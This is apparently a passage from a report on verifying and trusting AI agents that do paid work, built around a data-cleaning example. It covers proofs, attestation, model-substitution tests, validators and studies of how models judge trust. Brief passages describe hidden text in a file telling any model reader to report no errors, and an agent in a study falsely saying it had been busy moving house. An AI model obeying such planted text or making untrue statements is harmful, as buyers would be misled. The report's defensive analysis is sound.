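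### How small a change should count

Hu and colleagues leave open what they call the "granularity problem" of configuration binding. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions and replacing the model both produce a new hash, so the hash doesn't show how much a change matters. If every change reset the record, an agent whose operator improved it each week might never build one. If only large changes counted, somebody would have to define "large", and one new line telling the agent to skip difficult addresses could do more damage than a new model.

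Memory is especially awkward because it can change with every job, so a fingerprint that included it might give TidyRows a new configuration after each customer. But if the fingerprint left memory out, buyers would have no sign that an attacker had planted false memories.

Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks one by one until none of the originals is left. Several proposals answer it by tying identity to something other than the model:

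- *Governable Individuals* (2026), which is about robots that keep learning, ties identity to a signed commitment about what the robot may do. Its weights and skills can change freely.
- *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) suggests that a language agent's identity could be the signed sequence of its prompts and memories, even if the model changes repeatedly.
- *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) lets a personal agent move to a new model or server and remain the same agent, provided that someone with the authority to do so approves the move.

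These are reasonable ways to decide who has authority or who owes a refund. They are less useful for predicting the quality of a cleaned file, because under them an agent can keep its identity while its skills change, and the buyer is paying for those skills.

A buyer could instead measure a change by its effect on the work. TidyRows would run each new version on a fixed set of test files and keep its record if the results were close enough to the old ones. But small declines are hard to detect. Telling 94% reliability from 95% takes roughly 2,000 test jobs, and twenty declines of that size would bring TidyRows down to 75%, below the buyer's threshold. Comparing each version with the one that earned the record, not just with its predecessor, would expose the accumulated decline much sooner. The test would still miss failures that its files don't cover, so TidyRows could keep its record after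 a change that ruined every German address if no test file contained one.

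## Checking the work itself

A buyer that can't find out which configuration it has hired can still check the file it gets back. It can also ask for evidence of how the seller produced the file, or have somebody test the agent before hiring it. ERC-8004's validation registry would give agents a shared place to record such checks, but it isn't running yet.

| Method | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Whom or what the buyer must trust |
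|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the output | The file passes these tests | Any fault the tests don't cover | Whoever wrote and ran the tests |
| Re-running the job | Other agents got the same result | Mistakes they all make | At least some of the validators |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a genuine chip | Whether the program is any good | The chip maker, and whoever examined the program |
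| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced this text from this input | Whether the instructions were any good | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Prior audit | The agent passed certain tests on a certain date | How it does on this job | The auditor |

### Checking a random sample of rows

A program can easily test every row for simple faults, such as postcodes that don't exist. Other faults take a person to find. If TidyRows merged two customers, someone may have to look at old orders to tell whether they were the same person. Doing that for 10,000 rows is impractical, so the company checks a random sample by hand.

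If a fraction e of the rows is wrong, the chance that n random rows include at least one wrong one is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of rows are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. That chance is nearly the same whether the file lists 10,000 customers or a million.

Rarer errors take larger samples to find. If 1% of rows are wrong, a sample of 60 rows will include an error only 45% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 300 rows. Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour and needs 30 seconds per row. Checking 60 rows then costs $15, while checking 300 costs $75, which is more than the $60 the company hoped to gain from the whole job.

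One error isn't always a reason to reject the file. If TidyRows promised that at most 1% of rows would be wrong, a file with exactly 1% wrong meets the promise, but 45% of 60-row samples from it will contain at least one error. The company could reject a file only when the sample contains two or more errors. It would then wrongly reject the file with 1% wrong 12% of the time, and accept a file with 5% wrong 19% of the time. Checking 200 rows and rejecting at five or more errors lowers these rates to about 5% and 3%, for $50 of the employee's time.

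The employee makes mistakes too. Someone who wrongly marks one good row in 50 as bad will report at least one error in 70% of samples from a perfect file, so a second person should check the rows the first rejects.

The company should choose which rows to check after delivery, so that TidyRows can't be careful with only those rows. It should also draw some rows from the original file, because a customer TidyRows deleted by mistake won't appear in the new one. A random sample is bad at finding errors that cluster. If German addresses make up 1% of the file and TidyRows ruined all of them, 60 random rows will miss the problem more often than not, but deliberately checking even one German address would reveal it.

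Planting errors takes less work than reading rows. The company adds 60 duplicates of its own before sending the file, and a program later counts how many are left. If TidyRows misses 5% of duplicates, at least one planted duplicate will survive about 95% of the time. The planted duplicates have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. They should also be new each time because, as Chishti and colleagues warn, agents can overfit to tests they know.

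None of this detects a copied customer list, since copying leaves no trace in the file.

### Having other agents redo the job

The company could give the original file to three other agents as validators and compare their results with TidyRows's. This works best when there is only one right answer. Each validator needs about as much computing as the original job, and the company has to share its customer list with three more agents it doesn't know. If the validators work in parallel, the delay is about the length of one job.

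Honest validators that use language models may return different files, because a model normally picks each piece of text partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve this, because computers round the numbers inside a model, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that results change with the software and with how many requests the server handles together, and that one changed choice alters every later piece of text.

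The simplest remedy is to compare what the files mean. A program can convert both to a standard form, so that "St" and "Street" count as the same, and then compare the rows. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, which is easier for addresses than for a written report.

Another remedy is to fix the random choices in advance. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the provider and the checker use the same random seed, which leaves an honest provider almost no freedom in what it writes. The checker runs the same model and looks for differences too large to come from rounding. With just 300 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), the test almost perfectly separated the full model from a version that stored its numbers in 4 bits. The method adds no computing for the provider, but the checker needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

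An agent's tools can also cause differences. If the address-lookup service updates its records between Monday and Tuesday, two careful agents that do the same job on those days may disagree. TidyRows could give the validators a log of the answers it received, but they would then have to trust the log.

In refereed delegation, when two runs of the same computation disagree, a referee finds the first step where they differ and repeats only that step. This method needs only one honest participant among several, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). But it also needs exactly repeatable computation, which ordinary language-model services don't offer.

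### Attestation from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. When TidyRows starts its program there, the chip computes a hash of the program. The buyer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The buyer checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip and that the hash matches the expected program. If the program also creates a signing key inside the protected area, the chip certifies that key, and the program signs the cleaned file with it, the buyer can tell that the file came from that program.

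This protection adds little to the cost of computing. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced the throughput of language models on Nvidia's H100 chips by 4–8%, and by less with larger workloads. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, so the 1–3% figure may be a best case. If TidyRows spends $20 on computing for the job, an 8% loss adds less than $2.

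Attestation requires the buyer to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and to trust that nobody can extract secrets from the chip, for instance by measuring its timing or power use. The second assumption is weaker when the seller owns the machine and can open it up. Attestation also depends on particular hardware. *FlashProve-Next* points out that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

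This is the only method in the table that could stop TidyRows from copying the customer list. The company can encrypt the list so that only the attested program can read it, which keeps TidyRows's staff out. But the program could send a copy elsewhere, so somebody the company trusts has to read the code. Any outside address-lookup service would still see the addresses it receives.

### Proving a model's computation

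A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights or requiring trust in a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes using such proofs to detect whether a routing service has secretly switched to a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the reply in transit. Users can't reliably detect either from the text alone.

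The provider first publishes a short fingerprint, called a commitment, that fixes the model's weights. For each reply, it writes the model's computation as a very large set of equations. The checker poses random challenges that a provider with a false result would almost certainly fail, so it doesn't have to repeat the computation. Much of the computation is long sums, and a technique called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, the provider proves that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table. In practice, software derives the challenges from a hash of the proof so far, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages.

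Creating the proof is the expensive part. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters, as Xia and colleagues report. Two systems from late 2026 are much faster:

- **Sable** proves 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check.
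- **FlashProve**, from Anthropic and several partners, handles about 110 tokens per second on a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a cost per GPU of 72 to 94 times that of normal use. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

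Each system proves something narrower than "this model wrote this reply". Both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because exact proofs fail if rounding varies. Sable's version has the same most likely token as the original model at 86% of positions. FlashProve by default proves only one token of a reply, and it accepts truncated replies, according to Solberg, who developed Sable. Sable covers the whole reply but doesn't hide the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

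*FlashProve-Next*, an independent researcher's design, keeps the original arithmetic and checks a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

Suppose cleaning 10,000 rows takes a million tokens, which TidyRows processes in batches of 4,096. At Sable's rates, proving all of it would cost about $16 and take six hours on one GPU. That is reasonable for a $200 job but far too much for a 5.5-cent lookup. Whole agent runs can also be proved. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved one run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

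Few buyers could get such a proof today. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered one as a product. FlashProve came out in November, but as a prototype.

### Correct execution of bad instructions

Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment." Suppose TidyRows's instructions tell its model to leave any difficult address alone. If the model obeys, the proof is valid even though the file is bad. A program that deletes every difficult customer record would also pass hardware attestation.

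A proof also doesn't detect bad inputs. If someone has hidden an instruction in the customer database and the model follows it, the proof correctly shows that the model produced that output from that text. *FlashProve-Next* excludes the accuracy of what outside tools report, so an out-of-date address service can put a wrong address in a file without invalidating the proof. Zhu and colleagues note that a ledger can't verify whether a model's reasoning is correct, so recording the proof on a blockchain doesn't help either.

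Proofs and attestations are therefore most useful together with evidence that the program they identify does good work. If TidyRows has done 20 good jobs with one configuration, a proof that the same configuration cleaned this file makes those jobs relevant to judging the file. This would solve much of the problem of secret model changes. If the program has no record, the proof gives almost no evidence of the file's quality.

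### Testing for a substituted model

Attestations and proofs need the provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer can still check the replies for signs that they came from a different model than the one promised. These tests are more useful to TidyRows than to the company, because TidyRows rents its model and can send the model any question. The company sees only finished files, which also depend on TidyRows's instructions and tools.

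*From Models to Services* (2026) reviewed defences against dishonest providers and found only one for this purpose that a customer could run alone. This defence, model equality testing, compares the service's replies with those from a trusted copy of the model. With about ten replies per question, its median chance of detecting a distortion was 77.4%.

A model swap is harder to detect when the provider makes it for only some requests, and when honest providers use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems. The tester runs the claimed model locally and scores how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for a common shift. It then counts the replies that are still far too surprising. A test takes 200 requests, less than $0.16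 in fees and two to eight minutes on a GPU.

*API-TAIL* wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time in tests of 26 such services. When a tenth of the replies came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, TokenRhythm's adapted version of model equality testing detected no substitutions. But *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% swap, even with 400 requests, in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

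A provider can also save money by running the right model but storing its numbers less precisely. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested this on a very small model. A well-chosen question exposed the 4-bit version 42% of the time, so if a tenth of requests went to that version, each request had a 4.2% chance of revealing the cheat. About 72 requests were then enough to detect it with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the sampled rows. A poorly chosen question exposed the 4-bit version only 6% of the time, about the same as the false alarm rate.

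Outsiders can't run a closed model themselves because they don't have its weights. They can check a reseller by comparing its replies with those from the developer's own service, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does with one-token answers. If they suspect the developer, they can only compare its current replies with its earlier ones.

### Auditing the agent beforehand

An auditor can test TidyRows's agent once, and every later customer can use the result. Suppose the auditor gives it 12 files and it cleans all of them well. An agent that cleaned 77% of files well, the buyer's break-even rate, would do this about 4% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that the agent's success rate is above 77%. Showing with similar confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time takes 59 files without a failure.

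If checking each file costs $15, as in the 60-row sample, the labour costs $180 for 12 files or $885 for 59. Spread over 100 customers, that is about $2 or $9 each, not counting the auditor's other costs. The audit delays the first sale, and there is another delay whenever the agent changes enough to need a new audit.

TidyRows could also hire one auditor after another until it passed. An agent at the break-even rate would need about 23 attempts on average to get 12 out of 12, and nobody would hear about the failures if the auditors kept them private. Auditors should publish every result, or a marketplace should choose the auditor. Auditors who depend on sellers' fees also have a reason to set easy tests.

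There is little established practice for checking agents' work. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Jennifer Tang of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that benchmarks for agents' trustworthiness are still rare. Tang thinks leaving ordinary users to judge trustworthiness is unsustainable and expects third-party evaluators to do more of the judging. These evaluators will need to state in their certificates what they tested and how thoroughly, but Chishti and colleagues point out that there is no standard, agent-readable format for this information.

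### Work with no answer key

The company may never find out whether two entries for "J. Smith" are the same customer. Re-running the job only produces more judgments about the match, and a proof shows only where one of those judgments came from, so neither can settle the question.

TidyRows could still make the doubtful cases easier to handle by listing every merge it made, with the reason and the original entries, and leaving the least certain ones for the company to decide. If 9,900 rows are straightforward and 100 are doubtful, the company can sample the first group and read all of the second for about $40, on the earlier assumptions. It can then undo any merge that turns out to be wrong. TidyRows might put difficult cases in the "straightforward" group to look more capable, but the sample may expose this.

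Open-ended work leaves more to judgement. If the company had ordered advice on which customers to pursue, it could check the figures and the quoted sources, but it might take a year to learn whether the advice was good. Even then, it wouldn't know what would have happened otherwise. Expert reviewers can help, but they disagree with one another, so the buyer has to depend more on the agent's record and on whoever takes responsibility for the agent.

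### Who validates the validators?

Using several validators helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three validators misses 20% of bad files. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1% of bad files will get past all three. But if they run on the same model, they may miss the same faults. If 15% of bad files contain a fault that the model never detects, at least 15% will get past the validators, however many there are.

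TidyRows's agent may also run on that model, in which case the validators are likely to approve the mistakes it tends to make. A validator built on a different model might catch a mistake but be outvoted. The company should therefore check why validators disagree before accepting the majority result, and should use a mix of models, ordinary programs and people where it can. A file can also contain hidden text telling any language model that reads it to report no errors, but this wouldn't affect an ordinary program that counts invalid postcodes.

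A buyer or marketplace that picks validators at random should wait until after delivery to pick them, so that the seller has less time to bribe them. Validators should also submit their answers before they see anyone else's, so that lazy ones can't copy.

A lazy validator can also approve every file without checking it, and it will usually be right if most sellers are honest. The company can catch this by mixing in files it has damaged itself. A validator that finds 80% of bad files would approve five damaged ones in a row only about once in 3,000 times, so one that approves all five has almost certainly not been checking. Penalties can then discourage laziness, but the company still needs at least a few files whose faults it already knows.

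## How well language models judge whom to trust

A validator's report that a file is bad saves the company $200 only if the buyer agent acts on it. Credentials, ratings and test results reach the agent as text or numbers, and a language model can misread them, ignore them or give them less weight than a friendly message from the seller.

### What models report and what they do

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) found that how far a model says it trusts another agent is a poor guide to how it behaves towards that agent. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, and each model dealt only with a copy of itself.

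Some trials began with three rounds of small talk between the two copies. Others began with a friendly conversation that the researchers had written, or with an instruction describing the other copy as, for example, a long-term collaborator. Buyl and colleagues then measured trust with:

- a questionnaire of 18 questions from research on close relationships
- 36 investment games, much like the Trust Game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000
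- attempts at persuasion, in which the other copy argued against the model's usual answer to a contentious question

After small talk, GPT-4o reported much more trust in the other copy, which had done nothing to earn it, while DeepSeek-V3's answers barely changed. In the investment games, small talk helped mainly with Gemini, and it made DeepSeek-V3 invest less when the sums were large. But it made all three models easier to persuade, even though the wording of the arguments was unchanged.

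The measures often gave conflicting results. Small talk combined with a trusting instruction did the most to make models persuadable but the least to make them invest. Across all the preliminaries, the questionnaire scores had either little correlation with behaviour or a strongly negative one.

Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable, since many of the questions had sensible arguments on both sides. But small talk is not evidence about any of them, and a seller could use it to get a weak offer accepted. To measure how trusting a buyer agent is, a developer should give it offers from good and bad sellers and count how many of each it accepts. The developer could also show the model that makes the decision only the terms and the evidence, without the seller's chat.

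### Finding the saboteur but losing the deal

Accurate trust doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., October 2026) tested five agents in 20 consecutive negotiations. Each negotiation covered five issues, such as a project's budget and location, and lasted at most 15 rounds. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail, but it pretended to bargain in good faith. In each negotiation, at least seven of the 1,024 possible deals were acceptable to all the honest agents.

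The agents kept only one thing between negotiations, a score from 0 to 1 for how much they trusted each other agent. In some runs the model chose its own scoring criteria, and in others it followed a fixed rubric. In a third set, the model only counted examples of good and bad behaviour, and ordinary code turned the counts into a score with the beta formula.

When two of the honest agents were told to bargain hard, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of cases by the fifth negotiation. The beta formula was the most consistent method, at 89% or more for both main models. Over all 20 negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its own criteria, at about 98%, but Grok 4.1 Fast's rate was as low as 75% when it used its own.

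The table shows how often the group reached a deal when only one honest agent had instructions to bargain hard. The real scores come from the models' own criteria.

| What the honest agents received | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Real scores | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Real scores, with advice on using them | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Random scores, with the same advice | 55.5% | 33.5% |
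| Scores all fixed at 0.5, with the same advice | 49.0% | 31.0% |

Neither real scores without advice nor advice with meaningless scores brought a statistically significant gain, but Grok gained 23 points when it had both real scores and advice. To find out whether the advice had improved the scores or only how agents used them, Sarker and colleagues gave the scores Grok had formed without advice to agents that had the advice. These agents reached a deal 61.5% of the time, so most of the gain came from better use of the scores.

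Many negotiations failed by one vote. If the saboteur always votes no, an honest agent's proposal passes only when the other three honest agents all accept it. Often one of them held out for better terms and blocked a deal that every honest agent could have accepted. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations in the groups with two hard bargainers. The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely recognised in its reasoning that its own vote would decide the outcome (0.8% of cases).

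The instructions to bargain hard explain some of this. The result may also be specific to certain models, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal more than 94% of the time without scores. But a high agreement rate isn't always good. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 Mini agreed in 99.5% of negotiations but often accepted terms that were worse for it than no deal.

Buying data cleaning is simpler than a five-way vote. Once the buyer agent has an estimate for TidyRows, ordinary code can compare it with 0.77, so the model doesn't have to work out what the estimate implies. But it may still have to judge whether earlier jobs went well.

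### Can models reason about trust?

Models can talk sensibly about trust, at least between people. In a pilot study, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B) a series of invented conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. The researchers included a summary of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of trust in the instructions and asked the models to assess each person's goals, willingness and competence, how safe the relationship felt, and how much trust there was.

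The paper's first author answered the same questions and scored the models from 0 to 3 on how well their answers agreed with his or hers. On the opening conversation, GPT-4o scored 3 on everything except willingness, where it scored 2. In a later conversation, after the student had missed a second deadline, three of the models matched the author's view that trust was now low, while Mixtral scored only 1. GPT-4o also made up advice and attributed it to the professor. A buyer agent that made up a seller's promise in the same way could pay for something the seller had never offered.

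This is weak evidence about commerce, because one person set the standard, the models were given the theory, and the professor and student wanted the same thing. The models were also good at planning how to win trust, which should worry buyers. Playing a professor who wanted to recruit a student, they planned a warm reply, a list of qualifications and reassurance about the admissions process. A dishonest seller's agent could plan the same approach, and in Buyl and colleagues' experiments, a little rapport made models more persuadable.

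Researchers can also look inside a model. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-J-6B, a small open model from 2021. For each concept on a list, GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories that showed the concept and 100 that showed its opposite. In the stories for trust, Katherine either trusted or distrusted her colleague Alice. The researchers ran both sets through GPT-J and subtracted one set's average internal activity from the other's. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents the concept. Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite.

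Of five human theories of trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone's had the concepts whose directions in GPT-J were closest to the model's direction for trust, with an average similarity of 0.73. Marsh's theory was next at 0.70. An influential theory of trust in organisations, by Mayer and colleagues, scored only 0.45. It links trust to the willingness to take a risk for someone, and GPT-J's direction for risk was almost the opposite of its direction for trust, with a similarity of −0.85.

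The ranking depends heavily on which concepts each theory contributes. Without risk and benevolence, which also came out negative, the Mayer theory would average 0.72, almost as high as the top-ranked theory. It's also odd that stories about taking a risk to help a colleague point away from trust, so the method may partly reflect how the stories are worded. And a model could represent trust much as a theory describes it and still hire the wrong seller.

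### Screening messages with a model's attention

A model's internal activity may be more useful for detecting bad messages. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai et al., 2025) introduces A-Trust, a method that uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier piece of text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention "heads" in each of its 32 layers. For each incoming message, A-Trust averages each head's weight on the message across the layers, producing 32 numbers.

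The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, most with exactly one fault. A message might be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. For each fault, they trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise it from the 32 numbers. If any classifier's score is too high, the system blocks the message. When the factual score is borderline, another model with access to web search checks the claim.

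He et al. tested A-Trust on small teams of agents answering questions and writing code, while an attacker altered messages or made some agents introduce errors. A-Trust caught 77–90% of the bad messages, compared with 50–68% when a language model was asked to rate them. On physics questions in a team where every agent could message every other, an attack that rewrote messages in transit succeeded 94.6% of the time without A-Trust and 23.5% with it. But A-Trust also blocked 7–10% of messages when nobody was attacking and raised the error rate on ordinary tasks by about 1 to 4 percentage points.

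He et al. suggest that a model's attention reveals problems that its answers do not. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compared attention in Llama with ratings written by GPT-4o, a different model. They also trained A-Trust, their attention-based method, on thousands of labelled examples of the same faults.

Even if its buyer agent runs on a closed model, the company could use A-Trust by having a separate open model read each message first. A-Trust would probably work better against clumsy manipulation than against a competent liar. For example, "We delete your data within a day" is clear, relevant and well written, but web search can't show whether TidyRows does it.

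The system also keeps a record of each agent and removes an agent when more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 tasks look bad. In the tests, this removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. The rule suits a team whose members work together for weeks, but it would miss a seller that behaves well on small jobs and lies once about a $200 job, because far fewer than 80% of its messages would look bad.

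### Markets with agents on both sides

A buyer agent also has to choose among sellers, and its choice can depend more on the order in which offers arrive than on their quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft-led project, simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others represented competing businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Buyers didn't know at first who could meet their request or at what price, and sellers didn't know the buyers' budgets. The agents had to search, ask questions, make offers and pay.

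The best models of October 2025 came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. Every model tested also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a good offer.

This bias could waste much of the work that goes into building reputations. If the buyer agent takes the first reasonable offer, a careless seller with a fast server will beat a careful one with a record of 20 good jobs. Ordinary code could hold all offers until a deadline and then pass them to the model together in random order. The model might still favor the first offer it read, but a seller could no longer win by being quick.

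Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude, Anthropic's model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained for a week with no human involvement. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the market whose deals the employees later honored by exchanging the goods.

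Anthropic ran four versions of the market, three of them for comparison. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

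People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, their deals were rated 4.06 on average, and deals made by Opus were rated 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on what it sold or the prices it got, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. If this holds elsewhere, a company with a weaker buyer agent can't compensate with a tougher prompt. It could instead compare the price with quotes from other sellers, which doesn't depend on how well the agent haggles.

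The market shows little about how well either model would detect fraud, because the traders were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods and Anthropic didn't try to make it adversarial. Even in this market, one agent explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving house. No one had told it to lie, and Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into playing a human. Buyers therefore can't assume that an honest seller's agent makes only true statements.

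### Keeping records outside the conversation

Designers can reduce these problems by having separate software remember which agents have been reliable. Σ-Mem, the system by Feng and colleagues that records how well each agent has done on similar questions, works this way. It describes each question by a list of numbers, φ, scaled so that the similarity of two questions, φ·φₖ, is at most 1. An agent's score on a new question is proportional to

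Σₖ cₖ γᵃ (φ·φₖ)²

where the sum runs over past questions. Here cₖ is +1 if the agent answered question k correctly and −1 if it didn't, a is the number of questions since then, and γ is a forgetting factor. Suppose γ is 0.8 and TidyRows did its latest German file well but the one before it badly. Its score for German files would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Any number of good English files would leave that score unchanged if the system treated them as unrelated and they came earlier.

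In July 2026, Feng and colleagues had a central model choose among answers from three small models with different strengths, and changed which of the three was reliable to see whether the central model would adapt. On its own, the smallest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose the same small model more than 1,800 times out of 2,685, no matter how unreliable that model had become. When 90% of the history reflected the change, adding Σ-Mem raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 46.2% to 71.1%. The largest central model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 71.0% to 77.0%.

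When the history was evenly split between the old pattern and the new one, Σ-Mem lowered the accuracy of four of the five central models by about 2 to 4 points. A seller that secretly replaced its model halfway through its record would leave a similarly mixed history. On unfamiliar kinds of task, using the records was also only slightly more accurate than majority voting, at about 60.7% against 59.1%.

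Feng and colleagues' agents were cooperating, so they had no reason to answer easy questions well in order to cheat on a later one.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) accounts for dishonest agents. In the study, ten agents answered the same question and software combined their answers, giving more weight to agents with better records. A simple version of this weighting is easy to exploit, because three dishonest agents that have built up more reputation than the other seven combined can outvote them even when all seven are correct.

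MiniRep therefore also checks how well the current answers agree, uses a small language model to assess whether each one seems correct, and looks for signs of manipulation. It then gives suspicious answers less weight, even from agents with excellent records. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model.

The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods on 100 tasks of each kind. Under attack, three of the ten agents were malicious.

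| Task | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Labelling emotions, all labels correct | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |

The improvement is large only in mathematics, where the beta reputation system was the best of the other methods under attack. In eight tests on programming tasks where some attackers built up a good record before they started to cheat, MiniRep beat the best other method five times, by 1 to 3 points, and tied twice. Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from reputation and how much from checking the current answers.

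MiniRep assumes that agents keep their identities, that the software knows which model each one runs on, and that most of them are honest. A company that manages its own agents can ensure the first two conditions. In an open market, an operator could register a majority of the agents and misreport their models. The company would also have to pay ten sellers to clean the same database, which makes no sense when the clean data is worth $260.

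## Setting limits, deposits and checks by what can be lost

A company that can't afford to hire ten sellers for one job can still limit how much it can lose to a single bad one. On the data-cleaning job, it could lose the $200, get back a damaged database, or have its customer list copied. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) sorts the harm agents do into three classes, which fit these losses fairly well. The damaged database is reversible if the company kept a backup. The lost $200 is compensable because both sides can measure it and money makes up for it. The copied list is in the "excluded" class because nobody can undo the harm or reliably estimate it in advance, so a person should approve the action first.

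### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong distinguish six bases on which one agent can trust another.

| Basis | What the buyer relies on | Example from the $200 job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed statement, usually from an issuer | A credential naming TidyRows Ltd | It may be out of date |
| Claim | The seller's own description | The skills on the agent card | The seller may be lying |
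| Proof | Evidence that the buyer can verify | Attestation that a certain program cleaned the file | The program may be bad |
| Stake | Money the seller could lose | A $160 deposit | It pays only after the harm |
| Reputation | Reports of past conduct | 20 good jobs | The next job may be the first bad one |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Read-only access to three columns | It allows any harm within the limits |

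Unlike stake and reputation, constraint works even if nobody notices a failure and even if an attacker controls the agent. Hu and Rong therefore treat it as non-negotiable for agents built on language models. For actions that could do serious damage, they would rely mainly on proof and stake. Their general advice is to "start trustless, then relax", adding only the trust assumptions a task needs.

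### Four tiers of checks

How much of this a buyer should require depends on the possible harm, which Hu and Rong divide into four tiers.

| Tier | Typical tasks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Public queries, drafts | Claims and any available credentials, read-only access, limits on the number of requests |
| T1 | Small reversible payments, limited changes to data | Signed instructions, narrow and reversible permissions, lasting receipts, small refundable deposits, a minimum reputation before probation limits end |
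| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Attestation, proof or several validators for each transaction, access that expires, constant monitoring, a deposit or insurance to match the worst loss |
| T3 | Safety-critical work | All of the above, plus official credentials, approval by people, backup agents, limits that nobody can override, insurance for the whole organisation |

In every tier, agents must get the least access that will do the job and leave signed records that somebody else can check. Software should enforce the boundaries between tiers. If TidyRows's agent asks halfway through the job to edit the live database, the company's system should block the request until TidyRows has met the requirements of the higher tier.

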